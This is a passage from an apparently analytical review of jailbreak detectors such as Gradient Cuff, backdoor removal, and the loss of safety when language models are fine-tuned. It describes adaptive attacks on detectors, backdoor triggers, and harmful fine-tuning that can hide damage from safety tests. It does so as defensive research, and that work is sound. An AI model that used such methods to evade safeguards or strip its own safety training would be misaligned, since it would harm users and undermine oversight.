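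The second stage matters, especially for Vicuna, the more weakly aligned model. But the figures for hostile prompts also count prompts that the model itself refused after they passed both stages. With no defense, Vicuna refused 23.3 percent of the hostile prompts, so Gradient Cuff added about 51 percentage points. Its detection rate on Vicuna varied from 49 to 100 percent, depending on the jailbreak method. LLaMA-Guard did slightly better on Vicuna, although, unlike Gradient Cuff, it needs training.

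The phrase list is part of the detector and also decides whether an attack succeeded, so Hu and colleagues repeated the scoring with two AI judges. On undefended Vicuna, 76.7 percent of attacks succeeded according to the phrase list, compared with 46.4 percent according to GPT-4 and 42.5 percent according to LLaMA-Guard. The AI judges' figures are lower, presumably because many answers that contained no apology were also harmless. Gradient Cuff reduced successful attacks on Vicuna by about two-thirds according to the phrase list and by slightly more according to the AI judges, so its benefit there doesn't depend on the choice of judge. On LLaMA-2, Gradient Cuff beat SmoothLLM according to the phrase list, but both AI judges found slightly fewer successful attacks with SmoothLLM. Hu and colleagues attribute this to SmoothLLM's scrambling, which can make a harmful request meaningless.

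Hu and colleagues also ran adaptive versions of three attacks on both models. In five of the six tests, the refusal rate fell by no more than about 5 points. In the sixth, an attacker who saw only the system's answers lowered Vicuna's refusal rate from 69.4 to 35.6 percent. The attacker with the most access, who could see the weights and knew how the detector worked, made almost no difference, but they explain that this attack had much more trouble converging than the ordinary version. The speech detector had also looked strong against an attack that wasn't working well. These tests therefore give only an upper bound on Gradient Cuff's robustness, which a better attack could lower.

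### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to jailbreak it, and this changes what a detection rate means in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 90 percent of hostile prompts and wrongly stops 5 percent of the others gives:

- 90 true alarms out of 100 hostile prompts;
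- 4,995 false alarms out of 99,900 ordinary prompts.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8 percent, are real. If each alarm leads to a refusal, the service turns away 55 legitimate requests for every attack it stops. Catching all 100 hostile prompts would barely help. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. Hu and colleagues' test set is too small to show whether Gradient Cuff could achieve that rate, because it has only 100 ordinary prompts, and one false alarm among them is a rate of 1 percent.

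The burden of the extra queries also falls mainly on legitimate users. An ordinary prompt normally passes the first stage and so goes through all 110 queries, which means about 11 million model calls for 100,000 prompts. Running the queries in parallel helps a lot, but on Vicuna the average time per prompt still rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds, and peak memory from 26 to 42 gigabytes. Making users wait more than ten times as long is hard to justify for a check that rarely finds anything. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for concentrating on how many attacks a defense stops and often overlooking delay, memory use and false alarms.

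### Tests by other researchers

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Gradient Cuff on Llama-3-8B, a newer model, against six kinds of attack. The detector let through 7.67 percent of the hostile prompts on average, far fewer than several guardrails that use specially trained models. One of these, a version of Llama Guard that reads only the prompt, let through 70 percent. Gradient Cuff therefore seems to detect jailbreaks even with models and attacks that its designers hadn't tried.

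Zhang and colleagues measured a delay of 39.76 seconds per prompt with Gradient Cuff, when the model alone took 0.86 seconds, and they describe its false-alarm rate as "notably high" on several sets of harmless prompts. They had a reason to look for weaknesses, because they were promoting a competing method, which added 0.77 seconds and let through 2.51 percent of attacks. Differences in setup probably explain some of the gap between their 40 seconds and Hu and colleagues' 5. Zhang and colleagues' run of Gradient Cuff used only 1.8 gigabytes of extra memory, against about 16 in the original tests, which suggests that they ran fewer queries in parallel.

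In his 2025 slides, Chen rates Gradient Cuff's computing demands as high and recommends choosing a defense according to the safety budget and the deployment. Token Highlighter, a later method by the same team, finds the tokens that most push the model toward agreeing and weakens their embeddings. It needs one gradient calculation and one extra query, and Chen calls it the most efficient of the methods he compared. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it let through 7.55 percent of attacks, about the same as Gradient Cuff, but it still added 27.78 seconds.

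Other comparisons also found that no single defense is best. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one group tested 19 attacks against 9 defenses, and Wang and colleagues tested 9 attacks against 9 guardrails. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who reported that adaptive attacks had success rates above 90 percent against twelve published jailbreak defenses.

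One response is to combine detectors that look for different things, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that this is strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one detector. But after breaking several image classifier defenses that combined multiple models, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that groups of weak defenses still appear weak. The detectors' false alarms also add up, unless they tend to occur on the same inputs.

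### Safety as what distinguishes providers

Chen also makes a commercial argument for this work. In the 2026 paper he writes that leading models are plateauing on standard benchmarks because their developers use similar training data and designs, so reliable guardrails have become "a key differentiator". He goes further in the 2025 slides, predicting that "near-term models will all be similar in capability".

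Measures of practical work don't support this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent on the same test for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, more than sixteen times as much in thirteen months. The leading models also weren't equally capable, since the results table in that announcement lists about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5.

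Chen's narrower statement about standard benchmarks can still be true. When the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores bunch near the top, and the test can no longer show which model is better. The models can still be improving and differ from one another. Customers may well choose a provider for its safety record, but they also have large differences in ability to consider.

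Two of Chen's claims are also in some tension. He describes safety as the new arms race among AI companies, yet argues in the same paper that it should be a public good that researchers develop openly and across borders. If companies shared their best guardrails this way, safety would distinguish them less from one another.

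## Inspecting and repairing models, and the loss of safety in fine-tuning

A detector such as Gradient Cuff leaves the model unchanged. But developers keep updating their models, and an update can make a model fail safety tests it once passed. In *AI Maintenance*, Chen and Das (2023) argued that AI models, like cars, need regular inspection as long as they are in use. Their proposal covers both deliberate attacks and natural changes in the data a model receives. They suggest extending it to fairness, privacy and other parts of trustworthy AI.

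### Inspecting a model like a car

Chen and Das draw many parallels between car maintenance and AI. A collision test corresponds to attacking a model before release, and winter tires to making it more robust. An inspector first asks the operator how the model works and which risks matter most, then chooses tests accordingly. Some tests use a fixed dataset, while others generate new inputs to look for failures. If the inspector finds a fault, the next steps are to repair the model, for example by further training, and repeat the tests.

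They also define six levels of robustness, modeled on the six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the model can handle |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond what standard training provides |
| 1 | Natural changes in the data |
| 2 | One worst-case risk, such as adversarial examples |
| 3 | Several selected risks |
| 4 | All known risks together |
| 5 | Risks that matter to its users, with new protections added automatically |

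A fixed test set may be enough to check level 1, but from level 2 upward the inspector has to search for failures. The levels count kinds of risk and don't set a minimum for robustness, so a classifier certified only against changes too small to matter in practice might still qualify for level 2.

Inspection has to continue because a model "can be fixed but broken again later", much as car parts wear out. Inspection tools can fail too. Chen and Das cite the 2018 speech detector as an example of detecting adversarial inputs, but Tramèr and colleagues had defeated it three years before *AI Maintenance* appeared.

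### Removing a backdoor

Chen and Das's other worked example is a backdoor, in which an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures and changes their labels. The trained classifier works normally unless a picture contains the trigger, in which case it outputs the class the attacker chose. To repair the classifier, they point to a method from *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

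The user starts with two versions of a network, w₁ and w₂, which may both contain the backdoor. Earlier research had found that a curve of low training loss can connect two separately trained networks. Zhao and colleagues used the curve

w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, with t between 0 and 1,

where θ is a third set of weights that determines how the curve bends. They trained only θ, using a few clean pictures, to minimize the average loss along the curve. The user then picks a point near one end. At t = 0.1, the repaired weights are 81 percent w₁, 18 percent θ and 1 percent w₂. Nothing in the clean pictures rewards the network for responding to the trigger, which is presumably why the backdoor fades. A user who has only one version can fine-tune it on the clean pictures to make the second.

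On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on at least 98 percent of pictures before the repair. With 2,500 clean pictures, the repair cut this to 1.1 percent and left ordinary accuracy at 88 percent, the same as an untampered network's. With only 50 clean pictures, the trigger worked 2.5 percent of the time, but accuracy was 63 percent. Plain fine-tuning on the same 50 pictures removed the backdoor about as well but left accuracy at 46 percent.

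The comparison came out differently on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. With 250 clean pictures, both methods left accuracy at 89 percent, but the trigger still worked 63 percent of the time after fine-tuning and only 4.3 percent after the path repair. With 50 pictures, even the path repair left the trigger working 16 percent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains a path of backdoored networks and releases the two at its ends. The repair still worked, but the attacker couldn't tamper with the clean pictures, and the defenders had designed the attack themselves, as Yang and colleagues had done for the speech detector.

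Zhao and colleagues also connected two networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The networks in between had similar loss on ordinary inputs but were easier to fool than either of the original two. A user who checked only accuracy and the backdoor would miss this weakness, so re-testing should cover more than the original fault.

### Safety loss from ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a language model unsafe even if it was safe when its developer released it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which includes pictures. Each run made one pass through its dataset.

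Qi and colleagues gave the models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5.

| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
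| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Deliberately harmful fine-tuning did far more damage, and an attacker could even hide that damage from ordinary safety tests.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may lose their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with refusing harmful requests. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Adding examples of safe behavior helped only partly. With 500 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses was 19.7 percent instead of 31.8. With 1,000, it was 22.1 percent, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

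Some later models lose less of their safety in fine-tuning. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate raised the success rate of harmful requests by only about 3 percentage points. A higher learning rate reduced safety more, but also made the model much less useful. Newer models can still become unsafe when the fine-tuning data are harmful. After Peng, Chen and others fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on harmful examples alone in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), only about 3 percent of its answers to one set of harmful requests were safe.

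Companies that offer fine-tuning can screen customers' data, as OpenAI did in 2023, but screening does little about ordinary datasets, which contain nothing obviously harmful to remove. The companies can also test the finished model before releasing it. Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication, so OpenAI's safeguards may have improved since. The later tests used open models with no more than 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the largest current models, with their providers' safeguards, still lose safety this way.

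### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tried to explain the loss by looking at the weights. They moved an aligned model's weights θ in a random direction d and measured

f(α) = S(θ + αd),

where S is the percentage of harmful requests the model answers and α is the size of the move. They scaled d to match the size of the weights in each layer, so α = 0.1 means a change of about 10 percent. In all four open models they tested, S stayed low for small moves and then rose almost like a step. They called the safe region a "safety basin". Performance on ordinary questions fell off gradually instead, so a developer who watches only that may get little warning.

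Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful data moved its weights farther from their original values with every pass, until the model left the safety basin. When Peng and colleagues added an equal number of safe examples, the model stayed inside the basin and answered 0.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 95.4 percent without them. Qi and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5, so safe examples don't always protect a model this well.

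A basin that is wide in random directions may still be narrow in the direction of fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path of fine-tuning. They proposed a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over random moves, to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning, but they checked the prediction on only two models. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, yet after the same harmful fine-tuning Llama-2 answered only 1 to 4 percentage points fewer of the 520 harmful requests than Vicuna.

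Later work made the idea of a basin more precise. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of weight changes, within fixed limits, that keep the attack success rate below a threshold, and uses it to guide fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a minimum level of safety from the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. Much like a certificate for an image classifier, this bound doesn't depend on the direction of the change. But it applies to a model with random noise added to its weights, and it weakens as the distance grows.

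### Similar data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang, Chen and colleagues looked at the safety data instead. They suspected that fine-tuning does more damage when its data resemble the examples used for alignment. To test this, they aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B using either the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the fine-tuning data or the 5,000 least similar. They measured similarity by comparing the numbers the network computes internally for each example.

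With either set of safety data, the aligned model gave unsafe answers to about 7 percent of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the figure was 44.7 percent with the most similar safety data and 39.7 percent with the least similar. The rise was more than 30 points in both cases, and the choice of data changed it by 5. Using all 7,774 safety examples gave 32.3 percent, a larger improvement than choosing among them. The two sets also differed less than their descriptions suggest, because two sets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226.

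The gap on ordinary data reached about 10 points in a larger model, Llama-2-13B. After fine-tuning to summarize conversations, 80.3 percent of its answers were unsafe when it had been aligned on similar safety data, compared with 70.0 percent when the safety data was dissimilar. But the versions aligned on similar data were already about 6 points less safe on average before this fine-tuning. In one test with harmful data, alignment on dissimilar data led to slightly worse results. Similarity seems to affect how much safety a model loses, but these results don't show that it is the main cause.

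Hsiung and colleagues recommend that providers keep their safety data private, so that attackers can't imitate it. A provider could also keep several aligned models and fine-tune the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data.

### Safe LoRA

The remedy from Hsu and colleagues, on which Chen was a co-author, works on the weights and needs no extra data. It builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact update ΔW for each chosen layer. For every such layer, Safe LoRA computes

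V = W_aligned − W_base,

the difference between the chat model's weights and those of the base model from which its developer made it. It then projects ΔW onto V, which means keeping the part of the update that lies in the directions in which alignment changed the weights. If ΔW and its projection are too dissimilar, the projection replaces ΔW.

Suppose alignment moved the weights along only one axis, and an update moves them 3 units along that axis and 4 units perpendicular to it. The update's projection onto the axis is 3 units long, and the cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 3/5, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA leaves the update unchanged. An update of 1 unit along the axis and 4 perpendicular to it has a similarity of about 0.24, so Safe LoRA keeps only the 1 unit along the axis.

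V contains every change that turned the base model into an assistant, not only the changes related to safety. Hsu and colleagues replaced the exact projection with a shortcut, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which is about 250 times faster to compute. The shortcut also rescales the update, so part of the benefit may come from weakening the fine-tuning in general.

Their results on Llama-2 were strong:

- After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the success rate of harmful requests was 6.7 percent with Safe LoRA and 86.7 percent with plain LoRA. The model's usefulness score was also higher, at 5.62 out of 10 instead of 5.06.
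- After fine-tuning on conversation summaries mixed with harmful examples, the success rate was 8.8 percent instead of 45.5. The summary score fell by less than a point, from 50.7 to 49.8, and Safe LoRA changed only seven layers.

The 86.7 percent figure comes from checking answers against a list of refusal phrases. It probably overstates the harm, since GPT-4 rated the same answers only 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. For the model fine-tuned on purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer. Both safety and usefulness returned almost exactly to their original values, so the projection may simply have undone most of the fine-tuning.

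Later tests were less favorable. When Peng, Chen and others tried Safe LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with purely harmful data, it raised the share of safe answers only from 3.3 to 3.9 percent. They attribute this to the small size of the weight changes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that Safe LoRA made Llama models safer but consistently less capable, and that both safety and accuracy fell with a Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions. Hsu and colleagues had also warned that an attacker who knows the method might get around it.

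### Dynamic safety shaping

Peng, Chen and others proposed a different remedy, dynamic safety shaping, which changes the training loss. It uses a guard model, a separate program that rates text as safe or unsafe. The guard reads each training answer piece by piece and gives the probability s that the answer is safe so far. The loss for each token is then

s · (ordinary training loss) + (1 − s) · λ · KL.

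Here KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original aligned model, and λ is a constant. The model learns as usual from text the guard rates as safe, while the loss pulls it back toward its original behavior on text the guard rates as unsafe. A simpler method that uses the guard to delete whole examples fails when a harmful answer ends with reassuring text that causes the guard to rate the example as safe.

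The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The mixed data contained nine parts math problems, one part harmful examples and one part trusted safety examples. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Safe answers, harmful data only | Safe answers, mixed data | Math accuracy, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.3 | 89.5 | 35.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 3.9 | 97.1 | 34.3 |
| Deleting examples the guard flags | 79.2 | 94.2 | 35.6 |
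| Dynamic safety shaping | 89.4 | 97.5 | 35.1 |

Chen has described dynamic safety shaping as almost solving the problem. The table partly supports this. After purely harmful training, the method nearly restored the original model's 90.2 percent share of safe answers. But on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had compiled, 28 percent of the answers were still unsafe. With mixed data, the method was only slightly better than Safe LoRA or deleting examples.

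Dynamic shaping depends less on the guard's accuracy than deleting examples does. When the guard missed 18 percent of harmful examples instead of 3 percent, the share of safe answers fell by 22.9 percentage points with deletion alone, but by 3.8 with dynamic shaping. The method also resisted harmful answers with reassuring endings, because the guard had already rated the earlier parts as unsafe. But if the guard rates a harmful answer as safe throughout, the model learns from it at full strength.

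*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* also gives a theoretical limit on the harm:

harm after ≤ harm before + √(2ε) + δ,

where harm is the probability of a harmful answer, ε is the average KL over whole answers and δ is the guard's worst-case miss rate. If ε is 0.02, the middle term already allows a rise of 20 percentage points. At 0.5 it allows 100, and the limit says nothing.

The method also does little to prevent the loss of safety that Qi and colleagues found with ordinary data. If the guard rates everything as safe, s is close to 1 and the formula becomes ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of math problems, the guard's scores stayed near 1 throughout. The researchers report good safety even with no harmful data in the mix, but the method can hardly be the reason, because it changes almost nothing in that case.

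### The trade-off between safety and capability

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyzed how much capability a developer may have to give up to preserve safety. One strategy is to train on safety examples along with the new task, giving them a weight λ. Under the assumption that the model can learn either set of answers perfectly, the loss in task performance is at most

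λ · Σ D(x) · KL(x),

where the sum runs over prompts x that occur in both datasets. D(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, and KL(x) measures how much the two datasets' answers to it differ. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero, and safety need not cost any capability. A larger λ protects safety better but raises the possible cost on shared prompts.

A second strategy is to keep the weights within a distance r of the aligned model. The safety loss then rises by at most L · r, where L is an upper bound on how steeply that loss changes nearby. This fits the idea of a safety basin, with L small inside and large at the edge. In the experiments, staying close to the aligned weights preserved safety, but the model could learn less than when safety data was added.

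These are upper limits on the losses, so they don't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. The experiments used Orca, a collection of general instructions, in place of real safety data. Chen and colleagues measured how well the model still predicted Orca's answers and did not test whether it answered harmful requests.

The analysis points to a case that the tests of dynamic safety shaping left out, in which the new task conflicts with the model's safety training. Math problems and multiple-choice questions have little in common with harmful requests, so learning them need not conflict with refusing. But a hospital might want a model to answer questions about dangerous drug doses that its safety training taught it to refuse. If the guard rates those answers as unsafe, dynamic shaping holds the model back from learning them. If the guard rates them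 as safe, the model may also start giving them to people who should not have them.
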